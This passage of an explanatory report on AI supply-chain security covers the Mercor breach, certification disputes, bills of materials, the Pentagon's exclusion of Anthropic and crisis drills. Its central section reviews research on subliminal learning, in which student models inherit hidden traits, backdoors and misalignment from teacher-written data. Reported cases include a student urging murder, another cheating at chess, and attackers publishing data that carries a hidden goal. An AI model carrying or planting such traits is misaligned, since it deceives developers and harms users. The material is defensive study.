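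Mercor also credits separation, saying that the effect on customers was small because many of them run the work on their own platforms. A client that does this keeps its scoring guides and the experts' answers on its own machines, and Mercor supplies only the people. The client has to build and guard the platform itself, but this seems the best arrangement for a large developer because it protects the data from theft and alteration at the supplier.

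### Safeguards when the supplier holds the data

**Keeping less data** would have made the biggest difference to the workers. By the hackers' figures, interview videos and identity documents made up about 3 of the 4.15 terabytes stolen, or 72%. A supplier can check a passport once and record only that it passed, and it can keep an interview's score and delete the video. But suppliers have a reason to keep recordings, which can help improve the software that assesses applicants. Some of the lawsuits accuse Mercor of training AI systems on such recordings without adequate disclosure. Mercor denies the allegations.

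Training data can also be exposed when a company collects it in-house. In June 2026, Meta paused a programme that recorded its employees' computer activity for AI training after the data became visible across the company, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026).

**Deletion dates** limit how much data an intruder can steal. If a supplier records the same number of interviews every day for three years and deletes each after 90 days, only about 8% of them remain to be stolen. Tax records have to be kept longer, and backups need the same deletion dates as the originals. A case from October 2026 shows the risk of keeping identity documents. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026) reports a former Uber driver's allegation that an intruder used compromised credentials to reach images of drivers' licences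 that the AI company Fireworks held for Uber. He had uploaded his licence to prove his identity when he signed up.

**Client-held encryption keys** can protect finished work. The supplier encrypts each completed batch with the client's public key. After that, only the client can open it, so an intruder who copies the supplier's storage cannot read it. The method cannot protect tasks in progress, because experts have to read them. It also does not prevent alteration by itself. Anyone can encrypt a false batch with a public key, so the client still needs hashes or signatures. The supplier also cannot reopen old work when an expert disputes a payment.

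**Splitting tasks** between suppliers prevents any single breach from revealing a whole method. One company might write the medical questions and another grade the answers. Having more than one supplier grade some of the same answers would also help to expose alterations. But each extra supplier collects its own set of workers' passports and tax numbers, so protecting the developer's methods this way puts workers' personal data at greater risk.

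**Access logs** show who read or changed each file, if they are stored where an intruder can't edit them. They are the best evidence of whether anyone altered data, and they help identify victims faster. Mercor took 87 days after the intruder's last access to tell workers individually what had leaked, and it attributes the delay to a careful review of the downloaded data.

**Incident clauses** can require a supplier to report a breach within a set number of days, hand over its logs, pay for the consequences and let the client stop work. A client that learns of a breach on the second day can change its keys and hold back new scoring guides. Compensation is less useful, because a competitor that has learned a training method will still know it.

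Mercor's list of improvements covers audits of outside software, regular key replacement, tighter network controls, independent penetration tests and round-the-clock monitoring. These measures make another intrusion less likely or shorter. The list does not include collecting less data or deleting it sooner, which would reduce the harm from a successful intrusion.

### The workers' position

The experts had the least influence over Mercor's security, and the breach may affect them the longest because they can't change their faces or voices as a developer can change its training methods. A US Social Security number is also difficult to replace. Mercor said that the breach affected no employee data, but this assurance doesn't cover the experts because Mercor counts them separately from employees.

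Mercor emailed workers about the incident in early April and sent individual notices to those affected on 25 and 26 June. It offered them 24 months of free credit monitoring if they enrolled by 1 October. The service warns of changes to a person's credit file at one American credit bureau. It can reveal a fraudulent loan, but not the use of a stolen interview video to imitate the worker. A thief can also wait until the monitoring ends. Mercor has found no evidence of fraudulent use so far.

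Lisa Gill of Hawaii filed the first class action on 1 April, accusing Mercor of inadequate security. By 23 April there were at least seven, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. HR Dive reports that the plaintiffs in one suit want Mercor to pay, among other things, people's costs for preventing and repairing identity theft. None of the breach suits seems to have led to a ruling or settlement yet.

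Many workers' claims may never be heard in court. ClaimsHero, which has an interest in the matter because it recruits clients for claims against Mercor, says that Mercor's worker agreement sends disputes to private arbitration, so it is bringing many individual claims. In a similar case in January 2025, a judge in the federal court where Gill sued sent claims over a leak of 75,000 Tesla workers' data to arbitration because of the terms in the workers' contracts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Breach Litigation Over Staff Data Leak Sent to Arbitration* (2025).

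A separate suit alleges that Mercor wrongly treated more than 30,000 workers as independent contractors to avoid payroll taxes and benefits, according to Koo (2026), in *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*. Morse (2026) reports in *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* that Mercor has asked the court to send that case to arbitration as well.

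## Training data written by other models

Experts are expensive, so developers also have models write training examples. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now also filter web text, choose the better of two answers and judge results. Training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher, is called distillation. Developers use it to pass abilities from one generation of models to the next and to compress large models into cheaper ones, according to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026). Machine-written data also has a reputation for being cleaner and easier to control than web text, according to *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026).

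One known risk is model collapse, in which models get worse over several rounds of training on machine-written data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) contrasts it with subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait of the teacher model that wrote its training data, even though the data has nothing to do with the trait. A single round of training is enough, and the student may perform as well as before, so developers can't rely on a drop in performance to detect the problem.

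### The owl experiment

Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in a 2025 preprint, and Nature published the study in April 2026. Their main experiment had five steps:

1. **Teacher.** The team instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to love owls, without changing its weights.
2. **Data.** The teacher continued sequences of numbers. In a later replication, an owl-loving teacher that received 192, 437, 362, 144, 711 answered 654, 823, 571, 298, 436.
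3. **Filter.** Software discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. **Student.** A fresh copy of the same model trained on the remaining sequences. It never saw the instruction about owls.
5. **Test.** The team asked the student to name its favourite animal.

The team repeated this with other animals and with trees. The student named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Both students trained on numbers, so the difference must come from the teacher's preference. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code.

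In another version, the teacher was misaligned, meaning it tended to give harmful answers. The team removed numbers with negative associations, but the student still became harmful. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* reports that when a user said she had had enough of her husband, the student recommended murdering him.

The effect largely depended on teacher and student being the same model. For example, numbers from GPT-4.1 did not pass on a preference for owls to a Qwen model. The numbers therefore seem to carry small statistical patterns that mainly affect copies of the model that generated them, rather than a coded message that any reader could learn to decipher.

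### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this, which a toy model can illustrate. The model has a single weight *w*, which starts at 1, and two outputs, a number equal to *w*² and an owl score equal to 10*w*. Training the teacher to give a higher owl score raises its weight to 1.2, which also raises its number from 1 to 1.44.

The student starts at 1 and learns only to match the teacher's number. Its error is ½(*w*² − 1.44)², and the slope of this error is 2*w*(*w*² − 1.44), or −0.88 at the start. Training moves the weight against the slope. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is

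1 − 0.1 × (−0.88) = 1.088.

| | Weight | Number | Owl score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.2 | 1.44 | 12 |
| Student from the same start, before the step | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| The same student, after the step | 1.088 | 1.18 | 10.88 |
| Student from another start, before the step | −1 | 1 | −10 |
| The same student, after the step | −1.088 | 1.18 | −10.88 |

Both students get equally close to the teacher's number. The first student's weight moves towards the teacher's, and its owl score rises even though its training did not involve owls, while the second student's weight moves away and its owl score falls.

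The same argument works for billions of weights. Let Δ be the teacher's move away from the shared start, and let *J* be a table of how strongly each weight affects each output on the training data. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, show that the student's first small step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where *J*ᵀ is the table with rows and columns swapped. To see how far this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ:

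Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|².

A square cannot be negative, so the step never leads away from the teacher. It leads towards the teacher whenever the teacher's move changes the teacher's outputs on the training data, regardless of the data's subject.

The theorem covers only one small training step, but an experiment with handwritten digits suggests that the effect can last through a whole training run. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) trained a teacher model to recognise digits. They then trained a student with the same starting weights on random noise alone, to match three teacher outputs that had no assigned meaning. The student recognised 55% of digits, compared with 10% for guessing. When the researchers removed the part of each training step that moved the student towards recognising digits, accuracy fell to 10%.

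The theorem does not directly explain the owl experiment, because the teacher was given an instruction, which leaves its weights unchanged. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that such an instruction shifts the teacher's internal calculations in a consistent direction, and that the student learns a similar shift. Cancelling the shift while the teacher wrote its numbers removed nearly all of the effect. For four animals, including frogs and giraffes, adding the shift to an ordinary model did not change its favourite animal, and students did not learn those preferences.

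### How general is the effect?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect arises only when the student trains through a LoRA adapter. Later work by Feng and colleagues contradicts this. They trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student with the smallest possible adapter named the cat 87% of the time, while one that could change all its weights did so only 3% of the time. But with far more sequences, students that could change all their weights learned the preference too, so adapters strengthen the effect but aren't necessary for it. This puts smaller companies at greater risk, since they often use adapters because they cost less to train.

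The early experiments mostly transferred simple preferences. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, transferred more complex traits:

| Trait of the teacher | What the student learned from | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters correctly | Answers to unrelated instructions | 59.8% correct | 27.3% before training |
| Answers in French if the prompt contains a female name | Number sequences | 23.5% in French | 0.0% with male names |
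| Cheats at chess | Number sequences | Tries to cheat in 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |

The French rule is a backdoor, and the student acquired it without seeing a name or a French word in training. In the French and chess experiments, however, the student copied the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which a purchased text dataset would not normally include. The team also transferred the French rule through ordinary number sequences, but used 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000.

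A teacher model can pass on its traits without writing the training data. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) had students write their own text while a misaligned teacher only scored each token. The students still became misaligned, and more strongly than students trained on the teacher's text. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found that a biased model can shift a student's behavior just by choosing one answer from each pair. If a model replaced the doctor who graded the warfarin answers, its grades could also pass on its traits.

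### Transfer between different models

A shared starting point turns out not to be strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many students on number sequences from teachers that differed from them in various ways. They used two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo, and counted the students whose preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student:

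| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

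The rises between unrelated models are real but small. These models have at most about a billion weights, so the figures are only a rough guide to commercial models.

A teacher model's preferences pass to other model families more easily through ordinary text than through numbers. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), teacher models that favoured a country, a religion or a politician wrote short answers to everyday requests. The data still influenced student models from other companies after software had removed every answer that seemed to refer to the favoured subject. None of 11 defences applied to the data reliably stopped this, including a filter built with exact details of the attack and a model that reworded every answer.

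This may be a different phenomenon. Feng and colleagues report follow-up work in which people and models could often identify the favourite by reading the data. The informed filter caught, for example, "bin liners" and a reply beginning "Oh, love", both from a teacher that favoured the United Kingdom. If such traces explain the transfer, a better filter might find them. But a developer who doesn't know what to look for would be less able to find them than the filters that failed.

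### Defences tested so far

The simplest defence keeps the student close to the original model early in training. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, penalised students for departing from the original model's predictions, then gradually removed the penalty. Across five models trained on number sequences, this cut the average rise in the unwanted preference from 3.0 percentage points to 0.2. With worked maths problems as the data, it cut the rise from 3.3 points to 0.9, and the students kept almost all their improvement in maths. Rewording the data and freezing part of the network were less reliable.

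The defence does not always work. In the digit experiment, Kitkana and Arora found that it lowered the student's accuracy only from 55% to 49%. Feng and colleagues found that penalties on changes to the weights strengthened the transfer of preferences. These results do not directly contradict Yanagisawa's, because Feng and colleagues used different penalties and reported each student's results at the training speed at which it showed the trait most strongly. But a developer cannot assume that restraining training will help.

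Egan and colleagues look for the trait without knowing what it is. The teacher writes datasets for several tasks, and a separate copy of the original model, called a student, trains on each. The students learn different skills, but the teacher's trait should change their weights in much the same way. The method estimates this common change. Exaggerating it makes the model mention the trait in unrelated answers, and subtracting it suppresses the trait. In tests with animal preferences, subtracting it had almost no effect on how well the students did their tasks. The method needs several datasets from one teacher, and a person has to interpret the result because the method returns a common change even if the teacher has no unusual trait.

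Tests may still miss some traits. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a reliable test for traits carried by a model's vocabulary, but not for behaviour that depends on a hidden condition, which it leaves to records of origin and other controls.

### What to record and how to test

Reading or filtering the data is not enough, since a list of numbers can pass any inspection, match its hash and still carry a trait. The buyer also needs to know how the data came about:

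| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the generating model, with any adapter | A tuned copy can have traits that the original lacks |
| Its ancestry, meaning the models from which it descends | Transfer is much stronger if the student shares it |
| The system prompt and other standing instructions | The owl teacher had the ordinary weights of GPT-4.1 |
| Models that filtered or graded the data | A grader can pass on traits too |

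Suppose a contractor tunes Qwen3 for Saint-Luc hospital with practice dialogues that another model wrote. If that model was a modified Qwen3, the hospital should ask who modified it and how, and test the tuned model more thoroughly. If Kimi K2.6 wrote the dialogues, the risk from hidden signals is lower, though the tuned model could still pick up a bias in their wording.

The record identifies risky combinations but does not show whether the teacher model has a harmful trait. It can also be wrong, even with a valid signature. The supplier may lie, or an expert it paid to write answers may have copied them from a chatbot.

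The developer therefore has to test the student itself. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) reach this conclusion in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* after finding that preferences also pass between models that interpret images. The best comparison is with a control student trained on the same prompts but with answers from a model that lacks the suspected trait. Training the control roughly doubles the cost, but without it the developer cannot tell an inherited trait from a side effect of training.

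The test should use the same system prompt as the finished product. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. The student named the wolf 98% of the time with that prompt but only 13% of the time with no system prompt, close to the untrained model's 9%. Direct questions can also miss a trait. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal but mentioned the teacher's animal in stories and other everyday answers. Even a careful test can miss behaviour that depends on an unknown trigger, as with any backdoor.

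### Could a supplier exploit this on purpose?

Attacks of this kind on one particular customer are probably rare, because the supplier would have to know which model the customer planned to train and obtain a copy of it or a closely related model. The trait would also have to be one that transfers, and a different system prompt could suppress it. A supplier that controls the data has simpler options, such as swapping the grades of two answers.

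An attacker who publishes data for anyone to use faces smaller obstacles. Oskar Hollinsworth of the research organisation FAR.AI, who reviewed the original study for Nature, told Live Science that an attacker could train a hidden goal into a model and publish useful data written by it. The goal could then pass to any model tuned on that data from the same base model. A popular open model such as Qwen3 would be an obvious choice of base.

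The stronger reason for keeping records is that the transfer can happen without an attacker. Hollinsworth thinks accidents are more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies. A company creates the conditions for transfer by default if it tunes its next model from the same base as the current one, using data the current one wrote. An unnoticed fault in the first model could then pass to the second, even if the company removed every visible trace of it from the data. Saint-Luc can't check whether this happened with Qwen3 because the model's training text remains unpublished.

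## Inventories, certificates and legal duties across the three layers

A bill of materials lists a system's components and their origins. Developers can use it to tell customers which model generated their training data, if they know. It can also cover chips, cloud services and libraries, so it is one of the few safeguards that apply to all three layers.

### A short bill of materials

Suppose that a hospital uses DischargeDraft, an invented program that drafts letters to family doctors. Its bill of materials might begin like this (only LiteLLM, PyPI and Qwen3 are real):

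| Component | Name and version | Supplier | Hash | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | N7 accelerator, firmware 3.2 | Northchip | Unknown | A contract foundry |
| Cloud service | Backup storage, Frankfurt | Cirrus | None | Cirrus's own data centre |
| Library | LiteLLM 1.107.0 | LiteLLM | 5e1c… | PyPI |
| Model | Draft-2 | Medtune | a93f… | Qwen3-235B, tuned on Letters-24 |
| Dataset | Letters-24, 40,000 letters | Medtune | 07bd… | Doctors and a second model |

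Real lists are much longer, and software must be able to read them. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) recommends that each component have its own list of subcomponents, and that authors state what they do not know.

The list helps when a component turns out to be dangerous, like the password-stealing LiteLLM 1.107.0. A hospital with 300 programs and no lists might need half an hour to check each one, or 150 hours in total. With lists, a search takes seconds, and staff can go straight to DischargeDraft and replace its keys. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) also includes faster responses to flaws and breaches among the benefits.

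The search works only if the list is current. The malicious version was available for less than three hours, so a hospital that updates its list once a month could miss a machine that installed that version and later moved to a clean one. Software should therefore write a new list at every installation and keep the old ones.

### What the agencies ask for

On 12 May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, published minimum elements for an AI bill of materials. There are 50, in seven groups:

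| Group | Elements | Examples | In the DischargeDraft list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list itself | 10 | Author, signature, date | Nothing |
| The whole system | 9 | Data flow, intended use | Name and components |
| Models | 13 | Parent model, training methods, hash | About half |
| Datasets | 10 | Provenance, sensitivity, licence | Name, hash, origin |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software, link to a hardware list | The chip, without a separate list |
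| Security | 4 | Controls, certificates, known flaws | Nothing |
| Performance | 2 | Resistance to manipulation, uptime | Nothing |

The compute layer gets the least attention. Chips appear only through a link to a separate hardware list, if one exists. Cloud services appear mainly under data flow, where Saint-Luc would record the chatbot's connection to Microsoft's cloud.

The G7 agencies ask how the supplier created any machine-written data and which models the finished model descends from. They do not mention the generating model's system prompt or the models that graded its answers, though both can pass on hidden traits.

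The agencies also considered an entry for how much a system may decide on its own, but left it out because countries may regulate this differently. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) says the omission is worth monitoring as AI agents spread. A hospital, for example, would want to know whether a compromised program can send letters or only draft them.

The G7 elements describe what a bill of materials for AI should contain, but they are voluntary. In guidance updated on 5 March 2026, eight agencies led by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) put more pressure on suppliers by telling organisations to require bills of materials for AI and for ordinary software, and to prefer models whose lists name the sources of the training data. A hospital has little power over Alibaba, which gives Qwen3 away, but it can refuse to pay a contractor such as Medtune until the contractor supplies the list.

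A bill of materials is still the supplier's own statement. If somebody had poisoned the 40,000 letters before they were hashed, the hashes would not reveal it. The eight agencies also point out this limit.

### Why models resist listing

An inventory of the software behind AI systems can be long. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) examined 48 open-source projects that companies use to build and run AI systems, and found that they depend on 11,508 packages with about 392 million lines of code. Tools can list packages automatically, but models are harder to list.

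A model can be derived from several sources. A developer might merge the weights of two models, tune the result on a third model's answers and add an adapter from a fourth source. If one of these four sources has a backdoor, its users need to find every model derived from it, often across several companies. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that existing formats for build records cannot represent this kind of lineage.

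A model's behaviour also depends on other components. For example, a search tool uses a model to turn documents into numbers and stores those numbers in an index. If the hospital replaces that model but keeps the old index, the search still runs but may find the wrong notes, and the bill of materials doesn't show the mismatch. The provider of a rented model can also change it without changing its name. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% within three months.

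Finally, training rarely gives exactly the same result twice. Graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, and rounding makes the order matter. In the 16-bit format, numbers from 2,048 to 4,096 are two apart, so 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. This means that

(2,048 + 1) + 1 = 2,048, but 2,048 + (1 + 1) = 2,050.

Over a whole training run, such differences lead to different weights and therefore a different hash. An auditor who repeated Medtune's training would get a file that does not match, and could not tell whether rounding or tampering caused the mismatch.

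This weakens the eight agencies' suggestion that users rebuild a model from its published components and compare checksums. The method suits steps that give the same result every time, such as converting a file to another format. Developers can make the additions run in a fixed order, which slows training somewhat, but the user would still need the same data, similar processors and enough money to train the model again.

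### Problems without a catalogue number

Scanners check a bill of materials by looking up each component in public catalogues, which list known flaws by CVE number. A December 2025 study by Nguyen, Le and Babar suggests how much these catalogues leave out.

The team started from active models on Hugging Face, followed their links to GitHub and collected about 2.2 million developer discussions from the two sites. A classifier picked out 312,868 that seemed to concern security. Only 320 of these, about one in 1,000, referred to a CVE number. The researchers then read a sample of 753 posts and sorted what they found into 32 kinds of problem and 24 kinds of solution:

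| Area | Mentions of problems | Mentions of solutions |
|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 369 |
| External tools and suppliers | 339 | 289 |
| Models | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

A solution in one area can fix a problem in another, so the columns do not match exactly. But developers have far fewer remedies for models and data than for software, and the few they have are often indirect, such as filtering a model's answers.

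The one-in-1,000 figure probably overstates the gap in the catalogues. About 13% of the sampled posts did not concern security. The study's definition is also broad, and the largest group of problems, with 325 mentions, consists of crashes and incompatible software, most of which would never receive a CVE number. Even so, a scan that finds no known flaws in a model is weak evidence that the model is secure, because few people record such flaws.

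### Certificates and the allegations against Delve

Buyers who cannot inspect a supplier often rely on certificates. When attackers hijacked LiteLLM in March 2026, its developer was advertising two, SOC 2 and ISO 27001. For SOC 2, an auditor examines security controls that the company has described, such as revoking the keys of staff who leave. An ISO 27001 certificate shows that a company has a system for managing security risks. Neither shows that the company's software is free of flaws.

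LiteLLM had obtained both through Delve, a start-up whose software prepares companies for audits. That same month, an anonymous writer, DeepDelver (2026), alleged in *Delve* that the start-up produced false evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions for them and used auditors who approved the reports without real checks. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, the accusation draws on a leaked spreadsheet with more than 490 nearly identical draft SOC 2 reports.

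Delve rejects the allegations. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called them "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to Infinity Compliance. Inc. reports that Delve attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. Templates could explain why hundreds of reports describe the same controls in the same words, but not identical test results for companies with different systems, so independent auditors would have to compare the results with the underlying evidence. The allegations do not establish that anyone faked LiteLLM's evidence in particular.

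According to AllMind AI's *Popular AI gateway startup LiteLLM ditches controversial startup Delve*, LiteLLM left Delve for a competitor, Vanta, without waiting for an answer and said it would hire an independent auditor, while Delve offered its customers free re-tests. LiteLLM announced an updated audit report in September.

An honest audit can easily miss a lapse like the unrevoked key behind the October attack, because auditors usually check samples. If a company should have revoked 400 keys but missed one, an auditor who checks 25 of them has a 25/400, or about 6%, chance of finding the mistake. A buyer should therefore read the full report instead of looking for a badge on a website, because the report shows who did the audit, whether it covered the release process, what the auditor tested and which tests failed.

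### Duties in law

European law turns some of this advice into duties. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to include a bill of materials in the technical documentation of their digital products, as CISA notes. This duty begins on 11 December 2027 and covers at least the components the product uses directly. Manufacturers must show the list to the authorities on request but need not publish it, so a hospital that wants a copy should ask for one in the contract.

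Since 11 September 2026, the Act has also required manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products. Free software that nobody sells is largely exempt, so the duty does not cover many of the libraries in a system like Saint-Luc's.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses the model and data layers more directly. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them accurate, robust and secure, including, where appropriate, measures against poisoned training data and tampered models. Under the original Act, this requirement was to apply to most of these systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest for most of them, so a buyer relying on the article would need to check which date now applies.

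The United States does not generally require suppliers to provide a bill of materials. In January 2026 the White House budget office dropped a standard security declaration that federal agencies had required from software suppliers. Each agency now decides what to ask for and can require a bill of materials by contract. The chip-tracking rules in the pending defence bill would add a separate duty for hardware. Defence contracts can also contain clauses on supply-chain risk. In March, after the Pentagon excluded one of the contractors' suppliers, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) advised contractors to review these clauses.

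### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Two American laws allow the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, to exclude a supplier as a "supply-chain risk". Both concern possible sabotage or hidden functions, introduced by an "adversary" under section 3252 of Title 10 (armed forces) or by "any person" under section 4713 of Title 41 (public contracts). In early 2026 the department used both laws against Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

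The department had used Claude since 2024 under a contract that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the department demanded access for "all lawful uses" and Anthropic refused to drop those two limits. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) gives 3 March as the date of his formal decision under section 4713.

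The government first argued that Anthropic could reach into its models after delivery. It later gave up most of this argument and conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had criticised it in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" to protect the integrity of its models. This argument has some technical basis, because a hidden refusal in the weights would be as hard to find as any other backdoor.

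Anthropic argued that the designation punished it for its opinions, that the department had not given it the required notice and chance to respond, and that there was no evidence of sabotage. The company had offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the laws have separate routes for review, and the courts disagreed:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
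|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Main reasons | Retaliation for speech, no hearing beforehand, no fit with the law's definition | Sufficient grounds to see a risk, which the Secretary may weigh |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found the department's behaviour inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude, and the department kept negotiating a contract afterwards. Lin also noted that the department could choose another supplier.

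Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority of the appeals court in Washington that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider Claude's continued use a national-security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that he stressed at the May hearing that such models are unpredictable. That concern applies to every supplier's models, so it cannot by itself justify excluding only one supplier.

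On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words point to different threats. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, called a rehearing likely, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

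Until then, the second designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon. Contractors have to find every place where they use the model, and a bill of materials makes this much easier. The bill would show Claude as a component of a product that sends it questions, but probably not of one whose programmers used Claude to write the code.

Excluding a supplier makes sense when a buyer cannot test a component and has good reason to distrust its maker. But the decision is a judgement about the supplier, and neither court tested the model. The designation therefore gives a hospital or a bank almost no evidence about whether Claude is safe to use. It does show that a supplier can become unavailable at a few days' notice for political reasons.

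### Rehearsing a failure

Few organisations have practised for the sudden loss or compromise of an AI supplier. ANSSI organised a crisis exercise on 11 February 2025, during the Paris AI summit, because it believed AI and security specialists were not working together enough. ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025) reports that the exercise brought together 200 professionals of 20 nationalities from more than 70 companies.

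The participants sat in mixed groups, each led by a crisis manager and an expert on AI security. The facilitators revealed the story piece by piece and asked what each group would do next. In the first scenario, criminals exploited a critical flaw in an open-source model and stole data through an office assistant. In the second, a state attacker poisoned an airport's video surveillance data to compromise a critical AI control system.

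The discussions exposed several practical difficulties. Retraining a compromised model can cost too much and take too long, so an organisation needs to have a substitute model or a manual procedure ready. Investigators need logs of what the model did, so developers have to plan for logging when they design the system. Public security warnings are of little use if the data scientists who run the models cannot understand them.

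This was a tabletop exercise, so it tested what people knew and whom they would call, but not whether their backups worked or how fast they could replace a key. ANSSI published no measurements, and its recommendations summarise what participants said. It offers the scenarios, questions and instructions for free in English, and smaller organisations can adapt them.

A hospital could start with a one-morning exercise in which a facilitator announces at nine o'clock that LiteLLM 1.107.0 steals passwords. The team has to find every affected system, replace the keys, and keep the wards running without the chatbot. If the search alone lasts until the afternoon, the hospital's bill of materials is out of date or nobody knows where to find it.
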